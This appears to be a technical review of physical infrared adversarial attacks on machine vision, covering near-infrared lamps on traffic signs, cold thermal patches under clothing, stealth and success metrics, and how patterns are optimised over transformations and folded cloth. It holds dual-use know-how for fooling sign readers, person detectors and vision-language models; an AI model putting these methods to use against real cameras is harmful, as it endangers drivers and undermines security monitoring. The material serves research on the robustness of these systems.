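# Stealthy infrared adversarial attacks on machine vision: physical methods, thermal patterns and the trade-off between concealment and reliability

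## Infrared light, cameras and adversarial perturbations

An infrared adversarial attack uses light or heat that people do not see to try to make a computer-vision system misread a scene. For example, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shone an infrared lamp at a traffic sign through a transparent film with a pattern on it. The film blocked part of the beam, so only some areas of the sign received infrared light. The sign looks normal to a driver, but a camera that is sensitive to infrared records oddly coloured patches on it. The neural network that reads signs for the car may then misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

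Researchers study such attacks to learn how far people can rely on cameras in cars, security systems and drones. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of a decade of work, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) wrote that an attack should fool the model, escape people's notice and keep working when the scene changes, but that existing methods usually sacrifice some of one aim to gain more of another. Infrared seems to avoid this trade-off, because a pattern that people can't see could in principle be as strong as the attacker likes. How far that is true depends on the camera and on which of two kinds of infrared is used, since their physics differs sharply.

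### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input chosen to make the model's output wrong. Suppose a model f gives the right answer y for an image x, so f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, while a person looking at the same scene would still answer y. A digital attacker edits the image itself, so δ can consist of tiny adjustments to pixel values. A physical attacker has to produce the change with something in front of the lens. The change must be strong enough for the sensor to register and must keep working when the distance, angle or light changes. Physical perturbations are therefore usually larger than digital ones, so the attacker also has to find a way to conceal them.

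An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer. Zimmer and colleagues express the difference as a margin, which drops below zero when the attack succeeds. Suppose a network gives a sign 70% for "stop", 20% for "no entry" and 10% for "speed limit 50". The untargeted margin is the true class's score minus the best rival's, 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. For an attack aimed at "speed limit 50", the margin is the best score among all other classes minus the target's own, 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The targeted attack starts further from success here and gains nothing if "no entry" rises instead. The difficulty also depends heavily on the pair of signs. Zimmer and colleagues had more trouble turning stop signs into speed limits than turning one speed limit into another.

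An object detector, unlike a network that only names a sign, finds objects in a wider scene and draws boxes around them. An attacker may prefer to use a hiding attack against a detector, which makes it miss the object.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole model including its weights, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box attacker can use the weights to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's output. A black-box attacker tries variations and keeps the ones that help, which often takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Because "black-box" refers only to knowledge of the model, such an attacker may still need to know about the camera. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026)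 describes an attack on traffic-sign recognition that uses a spinning infrared display and no access to the networks' weights, but the attacker has to know that the car's camera lacks an infrared filter.

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a model or dataset that was not used to design it. An attacker who cannot reach the real target can train a substitute, design the attack with full knowledge of that substitute, and then try it on the target. This often works, but not always. NIST reports that it likely works because the class boundaries of different networks tend to overlap. Kühr and colleagues ran simulations on two networks to choose where on a stop sign to place the infrared pattern, then tested the recorded images on other networks. At 15 metres, a full circle of light fooled both original networks in every frame. It also fooled ResNet-152, a larger relative of one of them,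 in every frame, but it fooled ConvNeXt base, a larger relative of the other, in only 0.03% of frames.

A universal patch is general in a different sense, because the attacker reuses the same pattern on many images or scenes without recomputing it.

### Near-infrared and thermal infrared

Near-infrared light lies just beyond red, at roughly 750 to 1,000 nanometres. Like visible light, it comes from a source such as the sun or a lamp and reflects off objects. Humans can see light only up to about 760 nanometres, but the silicon sensors in ordinary colour cameras respond up to about 1,000. A near-infrared attack exploits this difference by adding infrared light to the scene or blocking part of an infrared beam. The sensor records the extra light as if it were visible.

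The resulting colour depends on the sensor, and Kühr and colleagues list red, purple and magenta as the usual ones. Zimmer and colleagues measured the largest effect in the red channel and found that the effect shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp's output stays the same. The attacker therefore has far less choice of colour than someone using printed patterns, and gets less contrast at noon than at dusk.

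An infrared-cut filter in front of a colour sensor lets visible light through and blocks near-infrared. Kühr and colleagues tested one image sensor with and without the filter. Without it, the two traffic-sign networks they used misread every image. With it, the networks read every image correctly, at an average confidence of about 93%. A near-infrared attack therefore requires a camera without such a filter, whatever the neural network and however well the attack is optimised. Some vehicle cameras lack the filter, partly because it reduces their ability to see in the dark.

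Objects at everyday temperatures emit thermal infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, day and night. Silicon sensors do not respond to it. Thermal cameras for this band mostly use microbolometers, arrays of tiny elements that warm slightly under the incoming radiation and change their electrical resistance. Other thermal cameras work at 3 to 5 micrometres, where daytime images also contain a good deal of reflected sunlight. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) reviewed nine public collections of infrared drone footage and assigned six to the longer-wavelength band.

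To change a thermal image, an attacker has to change what a surface radiates. They can heat or cool the surface, insulate it from the warmth underneath, or change its emissivity, which is how efficiently it radiates at a given temperature. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel whose emissivity can be changed electrically while its temperature stays the same.

A pattern made for one band usually has no effect in the other. A surface near body temperature emits practically no radiation below 1,000 nanometres, so its temperature doesn't affect what a silicon sensor records. Near-infrared light from a lamp, reflected off a sign, is far outside a thermal camera's range, so the lamp would affect the thermal image only if it warmed the sign appreciably. Printed colours also fail against thermal cameras, because two differently coloured inks on the same shirt appear as the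 same grey if they have the same temperature and similar emissivity. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that an attack on a thermal system must change the target's thermal appearance, not its visible texture.

The exceptions are materials that differ in both colour and emissivity. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) simulated patches made from materials with chosen colours and emissivities, so that one patch could disturb both a visible and a thermal camera. They had to optimise for both bands at once to achieve this.

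### How a thermal camera forms an image

The radiation that leaves a surface has two parts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect*, write the total as

S = e·B(T) + (1 − e)·X

B(T) is the radiation that an ideal emitter, called a black body, would emit at temperature T. The emissivity e, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that radiation the surface emits. X is the radiation arriving from the surroundings. The factor 1 − e appears because an opaque surface reflects more when it emits less.

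For radiation summed over all wavelengths, the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives B(T) = σT⁴, with T in kelvins and σ about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Take a surface at 33 °C, an assumed value close to that of bare skin, and next to it a patch at 24 °C. Set e = 1, so that nothing is reflected, and round the temperatures to 306 and 297 kelvins:

- at 33 °C, σ × 306⁴ ≈ 497 watts per square metre
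- at 24 °C, σ × 297⁴ ≈ 441 watts per square metre

The warmer surface emits 13% more. Nine degrees is only 3% of the absolute temperature, but the fourth power multiplies small relative differences by about four. (A camera takes in only its own band. Between 8 and 14 micrometres the relative difference is a little larger still.)

The 24 °C figure comes from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested cold patches against models that describe infrared images in words. The smallest temperature difference the camera could tell from its own noise was under 0.018 °C (18 millikelvins). A gap of 9 °C is more than 500 times that, so anyone watching the thermal picture would easily see the patch. Its concealment depends on people's lack of thermal vision and on whatever covers the patch in visible light. Hu and colleagues say explicitly that they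 did not try to make it invisible in infrared.

Surfaces at the same temperature can give off different amounts of infrared radiation if their emissivities differ. Huang and colleagues give an emissivity of about 0.15 for coated aluminium and about 0.90 for industrial ceramics. At 33 °C the metal would emit 75 watts per square metre and the ceramic 447, a sixfold difference. But the metal also reflects 85% of the radiation that reaches it. If the surroundings radiate like a black body at 24 °C, emitted and reflected radiation total 449 watts per square metre for the metal and 491 for the ceramic, a difference of only 9%. The metal then gives off as much radiation as a black body at about 25 °C. If the surroundings are as warm as the surfaces, the total is the same whatever the emissivity, and the pattern disappears.

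Huang and colleagues leave reflection out of their model, reasoning that a surface's own emission dominates when it is warmer than its surroundings. That is fair for the ceramic, but reflection supplies more than four fifths of the metal's signal in this example. The contrast therefore depends heavily on what the metal faces, and is strong under a clear cold sky but weak opposite a warm wall. Emissivity patterns may still hold up better than heated ones when the weather changes, as Huang and colleagues argue, but this does not follow from the formula.

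### Automatic contrast and missing texture

A thermal sensor typically delivers 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and the camera reduces this to 8 bits, or 256 shades of grey, before the image reaches a detection network. Most of the drone footage that Lenhard and colleagues reviewed came from cameras with automatic gain control, which sets a new scale for each frame based on what is in view. The datasets seldom record the scale, so researchers usually cannot convert a shade of grey back to a temperature.

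The way a camera converts temperatures to shades affects the contrast of any thermal pattern. Suppose a scene runs from 15 to 35 °C and the camera spreads that range evenly over 256 shades. A difference of 9 °C then covers about 115 shades. If a hot engine extends the range to 95 °C, the same difference covers only about 29, even though the patch has not changed. Some software limits this problem by ignoring extreme values. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) describes a method that sets black and white at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the image, which helps as long as the engine fills less than 1% of the frame. Other cameras sharpen the image and raise contrast locally, which can exaggerate a weak pattern that a global scale would have hidden.

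Thermal images also have little fine texture, so people appear as pale silhouettes with smooth faces. The main cause is that a surface's own thermal emission masks the texture carried by the radiation it reflects, the term (1 − e)·X. In daylight, wrinkles and weave are visible because they scatter sunlight differently, and objects at room temperature emit no visible light to mask this. Low resolution also contributes, since 640 by 512 pixels is the most common format in the drone collections. But *Why are thermal images blurry* (2023) simulated an optical and a thermal camera with equal resolution and sensor noise, and the thermal image still lacked texture.

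Increasing the contrast of a thermal image does not restore the lost texture, because an ordinary thermal camera records only one number per pixel, and many different combinations of temperature, emissivity and reflected radiation produce the same number. Xu and colleagues recovered facial expressions in complete darkness, but they needed an instrument that measures many thermal wavelengths separately.

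The attacker therefore cannot use colour or most fine detail. Heat also spreads, and Chen and colleagues point out that this diffusion blurs the edges of heated patterns, while patterns in emissivity keep their edges. Thermal attacks have therefore settled on coarse shapes such as blocks, curves and grids. The lack of detail also helps the attacker, because a network without texture information has to rely on outlines and on the contrast between warm and cold, and a coarse patch disturbs both.

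### Where each kind of camera works

Colour cameras with some near-infrared sensitivity are used in night-time driver assistance, and car makers are studying them for use in bad weather. Thermal cameras are often used after dark. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) list night monitoring, perimeter security and low-light traffic as uses for thermal cameras, often paired with visible-light cameras. They argue that a successful attack on the colour camera alone may be little evidence that the attack would work on a system that combines the two.

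Thermal imaging is also used on targets other than people. Drones with thermal cameras look for faults in building facades. These defects can be so faint that *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) subtracts the local background before running a detector on the image. *Optical Spectroscopic Imaging for Early Detection of Salinity Stress in Plants* (2025) describes the use of thermal imaging in crop monitoring. Chen and colleagues also list search and rescue and military reconnaissance as uses, and say they aim to help military equipment escape detection.

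Thermal detection can be unreliable even without an attack. The best drone-detection configuration that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed more than 40% of the drones. The hardest cases included very small targets, cluttered urban backgrounds and drones at nearly the same temperature as their surroundings. Researchers who report how often a patch defeated a thermal detector therefore also need to report how often the detector failed without the patch.

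## How concealment and success are defined and measured

Calling an infrared attack stealthy means little without saying who fails to notice it. Wei and colleagues want attacks to escape notice for a practical reason: otherwise the victim or a defender will discover the attack before it succeeds. With visible patches, people and cameras see much the same thing, so it hardly matters who the observer is. With infrared it matters a great deal, and there are four to consider:

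- a passer-by, who looks at the scene directly
- a person watching the camera feed, such as a guard at a monitor
- an image-similarity score, a formula that compares the attacked image with the original
- an automatic detector, software that checks camera images for signs of an attack

Whether it matters more to hide an attack from people at the scene or from people watching the camera feed depends on the system. Usually nobody watches the feed from a car's sign-reading camera, so the driver's own view of the road matters most. A security guard may see the scene only through a camera feed, so concealment in the feed matters more there.

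### Cases on which the observers disagree

Near-infrared light that a driver cannot see can be the most conspicuous thing in the camera feed. The spinning display that Kühr and colleagues built, for example, appeared there as a bright magenta shape. Zimmer and colleagues explicitly aim for this difference between what people and cameras see. The equipment is still visible, however, since a lamp beside the road and a fan mounted on a sign are ordinary objects that anyone can see. Kühr and colleagues argue that their display looks transparent while it spins with its lights off, but they did not test this on passers-by.

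They tested an automatic detector that looks for the colour that infrared light leaves around overexposed areas. It caught 79% of the attacked stop-sign images in the daytime tests and 99% at night, although people could not see the light in either case. It also raised two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images. At 30 frames a second, that many images make up 15 minutes of video, so the rate is about eight false alarms an hour. This might be acceptable in a system that flags footage for later review, but much less so in one that makes a car brake.

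A cold patch under a coat is also hidden from the naked eye but visible to a thermal camera, which shows a dark grid of curved lines on the wearer's body. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP). The patch is black by default, and they write that infrared invisibility was "neither assumed nor optimized", although their optimisation gives a small weight to matching the patch's brightness and contrast to its surroundings.

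Some infrared attacks are not concealed at all. A board of glowing light bulbs can confuse thermal person detectors, but it is obvious both on the street and in the thermal image. Wei and colleagues gave bulbs the lowest stealth rating of the ten kinds of object and light they compared.

### What a similarity score measures

An attack that exists only as an edited image file has no passer-by at all. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models*, added faint patterns laid out like QR codes to infrared images. They call the attack stealthy, and they define this by two numbers. One is the mean absolute change per pixel,

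D = (1/HW) Σ |x′ − x|

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, and H and W the height and width in pixels. The other is structural similarity (SSIM), a score in which 1 means that two images are identical. The optimiser pays a penalty only when D rises above a chosen maximum or SSIM falls below a chosen minimum.

SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both images. For one pair of windows it is

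SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The score for the whole image is normally the average over all windows.

Because both measures average over the whole image, they understate how visible small, strong patterns are. Suppose a patch covers 1% of an image and changes the brightness there by half the full scale. Then D = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as if every pixel had shifted by about one of 256 shades of grey, which nobody would see. If SSIM drops to 0 inside the patch and stays at 1 elsewhere, the average is still about 0.99. Yet a person would spot the patch at once. A high SSIM is therefore weak evidence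 of concealment unless researchers also report the score for the altered area alone.

Similarity scores are also hard to use for physical attacks, because they need a clean image and an attacked image that line up pixel by pixel, and a moving camera never takes the same picture twice. Even a perfect comparison of two infrared images would not measure how noticeable the attack is to people on the street, who cannot see the cold patch under a coat.

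### Naturalness ratings from a language model

Hu and colleagues instead used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, as the stand-in for a person watching the feed, and had it rate the naturalness of infrared images on a 5-point scale. Clean images scored 3.26. Images with the UCGP patch made to fool OpenAI CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, scored 2.33. Images with older patterns scored 2.08 for hot and cold blocks, 2.15 for a QR-like pattern and 2.21 for a grid.

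The new patch scores slightly higher than the older ones, but it is 0.12 points above the grid and 0.93 below a clean image. On another model, Meta-CLIP, the grid scored 2.26 and the new patch 2.25. GPT-5 evidently rated all the patched images as less natural than clean ones. Even the clean images scored well below 5, possibly because they come from a collection of infrared images synthesised from ordinary photographs.

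GPT-5's ratings cannot show how likely a guard is to notice a patch, since an image can look odd without arousing suspicion, or look natural except for one suspicious detail. They also don't show what a passer-by would notice, because GPT-5 rated the infrared image, not the view on the street. Hu and colleagues call the scores a sanity check and leave larger tests with people to future work.

### What people notice

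Researchers mostly infer that infrared attacks are concealed from passers-by, because people cannot see the wavelength or because clothing covers the patch. Experiments with participants have mainly tested visible patterns. Their results do not apply to infrared attacks, but their designs could, though participants' answers depend heavily on what the researchers ask.

The simplest test of concealment is whether an image looks natural. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people recruited online saw attacked images one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic", giving 1,953 judgments in total. They judged images with a conventional patch natural 19.0% of the time, and images with an attack disguised as a natural style 80.7% of the time. The comparison included no unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show whether the disguised attack looks as natural as a real image.

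Other studies collected finer judgements. For *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), 126 participants viewed images for 2.5 seconds each while a device tracked their eyes, then rated each image from 1 to 5. Every image received at least ten ratings. A similar study on thermal images would directly check GPT-5's scores. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 participants ranked sets of three patches by naturalness, and some placed computer-generated patches above real images. However, a patch that ranks first for naturalness can still be conspicuous on a shirt.

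A stricter test is to ask people to find the attack. The 28 participants in *IAP* (2025) all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of a clean and an attacked image and could choose the left one, the right one, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They correctly picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for one patch method and 94.5% for another. Passers-by have no clean copy to compare and no reason to look for an attack, so 94.5% probably overstates how often they would notice that patch. The 4.2% is more convincing evidence of concealment, because the participants usually missed the change even though they were looking for it and had the original image beside it.

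People may also notice something odd without acting on it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), 100 online participants judged when they would take over from an automated lane-keeping system as it approached an adversarial patch on the road. The researchers did not tell them that the study concerned security. Even with the least concealed version, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack began to work. The better concealed versions prompted about as many takeovers as a harmless road patch of the same base colour. This comparison separates suspicion of the adversarial pattern from ordinary caution about a patched road.

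In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 80% of participants would have taken over driving on seeing a physical patch from earlier work. For the faintest digital patches, fewer than 20% would have done so after seeing still images, and none after seeing video. Still images may therefore overstate what people notice while driving.

What participants know beforehand can distort any of these results. The 60 people who watched simulated drives for *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) believed the study was about weather, and the researchers excluded anyone who had guessed its purpose. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a colour-vision test before the study begins, because colour-blind participants would probably rate attacks as better hidden than they are. The test would suit near-infrared attacks,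 which appear in the camera feed largely as a patch of wrong colour. The paper also proposes attention checks and a continuous rating scale, because yes-or-no answers don't distinguish an attack that barely convinces people from one that nobody can see.

Success also depends on human judgement, because an attack counts only if a person would still read the sign correctly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study in which 121 participants judged how inconspicuous various fake signs were and what they showed. For one attack whose pattern contained the word "STOP", 68% took the result for a stop sign, so a network that gives the same answer has hardly made a mistake.

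### What counts as a success

Attack success rate is the share of tested images or frames in which the attack produces the intended error. The rate depends on which images the researchers include. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 people when nobody wears a patch. When everyone wears one, it finds only 15, all of them among the original 60. Wei and colleagues' formula counts only the people found originally, so the rate is 45/60, or 75%. Dividing all 85 misses by all 100 people gives 85%. The gap grows as the attack gets weaker. A patch with no effect would score 0% by the formula and 40% by the second method.

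Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in their digital tests by keeping only images that the model rated more than 50% likely to show a person. In the QR-code study, Chen and colleagues keep only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The choice matters little for Zimmer and colleagues because their two main sign-reading networks classified about 99% of clean images correctly.

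What counts as success also depends on the error an attack is meant to cause. Hu and colleagues' attack, UCGP, is untargeted, so any answer other than "person" counts, whereas the QR-code attack is targeted and must produce a particular wrong answer. A higher success rate for UCGP would therefore not by itself make it the stronger attack.

Open-ended answers can't be checked against a single correct label, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 score how well each caption matched its image, from 0 to 100. Captions of clean images scored only 63 to 73, so an attack's effect should be judged by the drop from the clean score, not by the score under attack.

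For detectors, researchers often report the drop in average precision instead. A detector gives each box a confidence score and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually reports more false boxes (lower precision). Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve.

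Average precision and success rate can give opposite results for the same attack. For example, a patch might cut the confidence for every person from 0.9 to 0.4, in scenes where all false boxes score below 0.2. A system that reports boxes above 0.5 then misses everyone, so the success rate is 100%. But the people still rank above all the false boxes, so average precision computed over all the boxes does not change. Conversely, a patch that creates confident false boxes can sharply lower average precision while the detector still finds every person. For a hiding attack, the success rate at the threshold the real system uses is more relevant, provided the paper gives that threshold.

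### Frames and encounters

A car photographs a sign many times in a single pass. Most published success rates for moving cameras are the share of frames in which the attack works, and readers can easily mistake them for the chance that the car gets the sign wrong.

Kühr and colleagues drove past a speed-limit sign five times at up to 10 km/h. One network, ResNet-50, misread between 28% and 64% of the frames, depending on the run. Whether the car would have misread the sign depends on how its software combines frames. The attack fails in all five runs if a single correct reading is enough. If the software uses the majority reading, the attack succeeds in the two runs where more than half the frames were misread, at least when the wrong frames agree on one answer.

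Errors also cluster by distance. In stationary tests with the same 15-centimetre display showing a full circle, ResNet-50 misread every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres and none at 5 metres. The average error rate is 75%, but it matters more that the car reads the sign correctly only at the very end. At 50 km/h it covers the last 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so the correct reading may come too late for it to react.

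In outdoor tests by Zimmer and colleagues with a stationary camera, the attack to raise a speed limit worked with eight of ten patterns, a success rate of 80%. From a car moving at 10 km/h the rate was 93.7%, but this is a share of frames rather than patterns, so the two figures do not show that driving makes the attack more reliable.

Counting frames also makes a sample look larger than it is. Hu and colleagues filmed for 80 to 90 seconds in each of two settings and sampled three frames a second to reduce repetition between neighbouring frames. This gave about 250 frames per setting. The attack succeeded in 71% of frames indoors and 74% outdoors. Even if each frame were an independent trial, the standard error of this 3-point difference would be about 4 percentage points. Frames a third of a second apart are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Hu and colleagues suggest that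 the busier outdoor background may explain part of the difference, but it may be due to chance.

### Controls

A physical attack adds equipment to the scene, which might cause errors by itself. A board of bulbs, for example, covers part of the body and blocks its heat, so the natural control is the same board with the bulbs off.

Kühr and colleagues ran the equivalent test by leaving their display spinning in front of the stop sign with its lights off. Both networks used to plan the attack classified every image correctly, so the fan alone did not cause the errors. In the transfer tests, however, a version of ResNet-50 trained on general photographs made a non-negligible number of errors at 15 and 20 metres even with the lights off. Its 100% error rate at those distances under attack is therefore not wholly due to the infrared light.

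Control tests can show whether an attack depends on the light's pattern or position, or whether light alone is enough. Zimmer and colleagues checked that their networks still read the sign correctly under a plain infrared spot, which implies that the pattern on the film caused the errors. Kühr and colleagues moved their display to a part of the stop sign where their simulations predicted little effect. At 5 metres, the move reduced ResNet-50's error rate with a full circle of light from 100% to about 1%. At 20 metres, the error rate was 100% in both positions. Placement therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect at 5 metres but made no difference for this network at 20 metres.

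Comparing an optimised pattern with a random one of the same kind shows how much the optimisation contributes. In Hu and colleagues' digital tests, a curved grid fooled OpenAI CLIP in 94% of images when its layout was optimised and 5% when it was random. In a digital test by Zimmer and colleagues, randomly placed squares did about half as well as optimised ones, so much of that attack's untargeted success evidently comes simply from disturbing the sign.

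Scores other than success rates also need a baseline. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports "invisibility" and "imperceptibility" scores that describe a network's motion estimates, not what people see. The invisibility score was already 0.81 to 0.90 without an attack.

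## Turning a computed pattern into a physical one

An optimiser produces a list of numbers, or parameters, that define a drawn pattern. The attacker makes an object from the drawing, a camera records light or heat from the object, and the model receives the camera's image.

Attacks differ in how they turn computed parameters into a physical pattern. In the traffic-sign attack by Zimmer and colleagues, the parameters are the positions of small squares, which a film and a lamp turn into light and shade on the sign. The parameters of UCGP describe a grid of curves, which becomes an arrangement of cold patches under a coat. The attack by You and colleagues needs no drawn pattern, because its parameters are the brightness levels of infrared lamps, which a controller sets directly.

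Each step between the computed pattern and the camera image introduces errors. Printers and materials reproduce the pattern imperfectly, cloth folds, and the camera adds noise and adjusts the contrast. A pattern that fools the model in digital form may therefore fail as a physical object.

### The general objective

Hu and colleagues write the optimisation problem for UCGP in a form that fits most attacks of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, the best parameters are

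θ* = arg min E[ L( f( t( R(x, P(θ, ω), b) ) ) ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- θ stands for the parameters, and P(θ, ω) is the pattern they define after a deformation ω, such as a fold in the cloth.
- x is a clean image, and b is the region of it where the pattern goes, for instance a person's chest.
- R draws the deformed pattern onto that region.
- t changes the whole picture as a new viewpoint, a change in brightness or sensor noise would.
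- f is the model, and L is the loss, a number that gets lower as the attack gets closer to success.
- E is the average over images, viewing conditions and deformations, and "arg min" means the θ that makes this average smallest.

Cloth folds before the camera sees it, so ω is applied first, to the pattern alone, and t is then applied to the finished picture. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Hu and colleagues estimate it from random combinations of a fold and a viewing condition. They use one θ for all images, which makes the result a universal patch. An attacker targeting a single stop sign could drop the average over images and keep the rest.

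The loss depends on the target. Zimmer and colleagues use the margin between class scores. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) uses a detector's confidence that it has found a person. UCGP's loss measures changes in the model's internal representation of the image.

### Expectation over transformation

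Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced averaging over viewing conditions, which they called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier attacks optimised a pattern for one fixed image, and a small change of angle or lighting often made them fail. Athalye and colleagues instead drew a new random set of transformations at each step, calculated how every part of the pattern affected the average result, and adjusted the pattern accordingly.

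The method was applied to solid objects by including a 3D renderer in the transformation t. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels on the object's surface, plus a constant. The optimiser can therefore trace an error in the model's output back to specific points on the surface.

In simulation, the method produced the chosen wrong answer in 96.4% of random views for flat images and 83.4% for 3D objects. Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The model classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. It classified the turtle correctly in only 2 photographs and the baseball in 10, and gave a different wrong answer in the rest.

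The method optimises only for the transformations that the designer chose to simulate. Athalye and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee outside them, and that a complete simulation would have to model every physical effect. But simulating a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger pattern, and in the extreme case, no pattern can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Zimmer and colleagues keep their simulated ranges modest because overly complex transformations make it hard to find any pattern that works.

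Infrared adds effects that are hard to simulate. Hu and colleagues say that their model does not fully cover how different materials respond to heat, changes in air temperature, or the camera's processing. For example, random changes in brightness and contrast only roughly approximate automatic gain control.

### When the average picks the wrong pattern

A good average does not necessarily mean that a pattern works often. Suppose a designer tests two patterns in four views and uses a margin as the loss, so that a negative value means success:

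| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.075 | −0.0625 |
| Successes | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Averaging ranks A above B, even though A succeeds only once and B succeeds every time. A's large margin in the first view outweighs its three failures, although a margin of −0.9 fools the model no more than a margin of −0.02 does. A search that stops once the average drops below zero would also accept A.

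Counting successes would solve this example, but a count is of little use early in a search, because almost every candidate scores zero at first, including those that are closer to succeeding.

It can help to maximise the logarithm of the target's probability instead, as Athalye and colleagues do. This penalises clear failures heavily and gives little extra credit for raising a probability that is already high. If the model in the example has only two classes, A's margins correspond to target probabilities of 95%, 40%, 35% and 45%, and B's to probabilities between 51% and 55%. The average negative logarithm is then 0.70 for A and 0.63 for B, so B scores better.

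Another option is to optimise the worst case. A's worst loss is 0.30 and B's is −0.02, so this too favours B. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, do something similar across detectors instead of views. Their method gives more weight to whichever detector is hardest to fool, and a setting adjusts the balance continuously between the worst case and the plain average. But the worst case can't distinguish good patterns from bad ones if one view shows the wearer from behind and the pattern is only on the front, because every pattern fails equally in that view.

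### Modelling folded cloth

Rotating or shrinking a picture does not reproduce the way a shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks. Most researchers model this with a thin-plate spline, a smooth distortion that the designer controls by moving a few chosen points. For a point p with coordinates (u, v), the displacement in one direction is

d(p) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ cᵢ U(|p − pᵢ|), with U(r) = r² log r

where the pᵢ are the control points. The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole pattern evenly. The sum adds the bending, and each weight cᵢ sets how strongly one control point contributes to it. The designer decides how far each control point moves, and a set of linear equations then gives the a's and c's. Horizontal and vertical movements each have their own set.

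For instance, if every control point moves two centimetres to the right, a₀ = 2 and all the other terms are zero, so the pattern slides without bending. If only one point moves, the bending weights are nonzero, and the cloth around that point moves with it.

The control points can follow real wrinkles or invented ones. Xu and colleagues filmed a person in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print and tracked how its corners moved between frames. Hu and colleagues generated random movements instead, which takes less work but may include folds that real clothing never makes. Xu and colleagues' visible-light pattern hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of cases in digital tests and 57% in physical ones. An earlier pattern, designed for flat cardboard, worked in only 18% of cases when printed on a T-shirt.

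The distortion affects which pattern the search selects only if it is applied during the search. UCGP's optimiser scores every candidate on warped versions of it. The published algorithm of Tiliwalidi and colleagues scores unwarped candidates and applies the distortion afterwards, although their description of the method is less clear about the order.

A thin-plate spline also bends only a flat picture, so it does not model one fold covering another or a pattern disappearing around the side of the body. For visible patterns, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) combined such splines with a 3D model of the clothes to cover more viewing angles. Even this combination would leave out changes in temperature. Cloth can warm or cool as it moves towards or away from the skin, so a fold may alter a thermal pattern's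 contrast as well as its shape.

### Why designers use blocks, curves and grids

Most infrared attacks restrict the pattern to a family of simple shapes rather than letting the optimiser choose every pixel freely. This is partly because thermal images hold little fine detail and thousands of separate dots are hard to cut or attach. Hu and colleagues warn that an unrestricted search may pick isolated pixels that raise the digital score but vanish in a real thermal image.

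Simple shapes also make the search easier. UCGP divides its patch into a 5 by 5 grid of cells. Each cell has a parameter that switches its outline on or off, and each edge has one that sets how far it bends. The 25 cells and 60 edges give 85 parameters, whereas even a small patch has thousands of pixels. Hu and colleagues also limit the bending, because strongly bent edges cross each other and make the patch hard to build.

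They tested how much this design contributes by changing one part of it at a time and attacking 300 digital images. The success rates on OpenAI CLIP were:

| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Curved grid | 94.33% |
| Free pixels | 30.33% |
| Straight segments | 7.00% |
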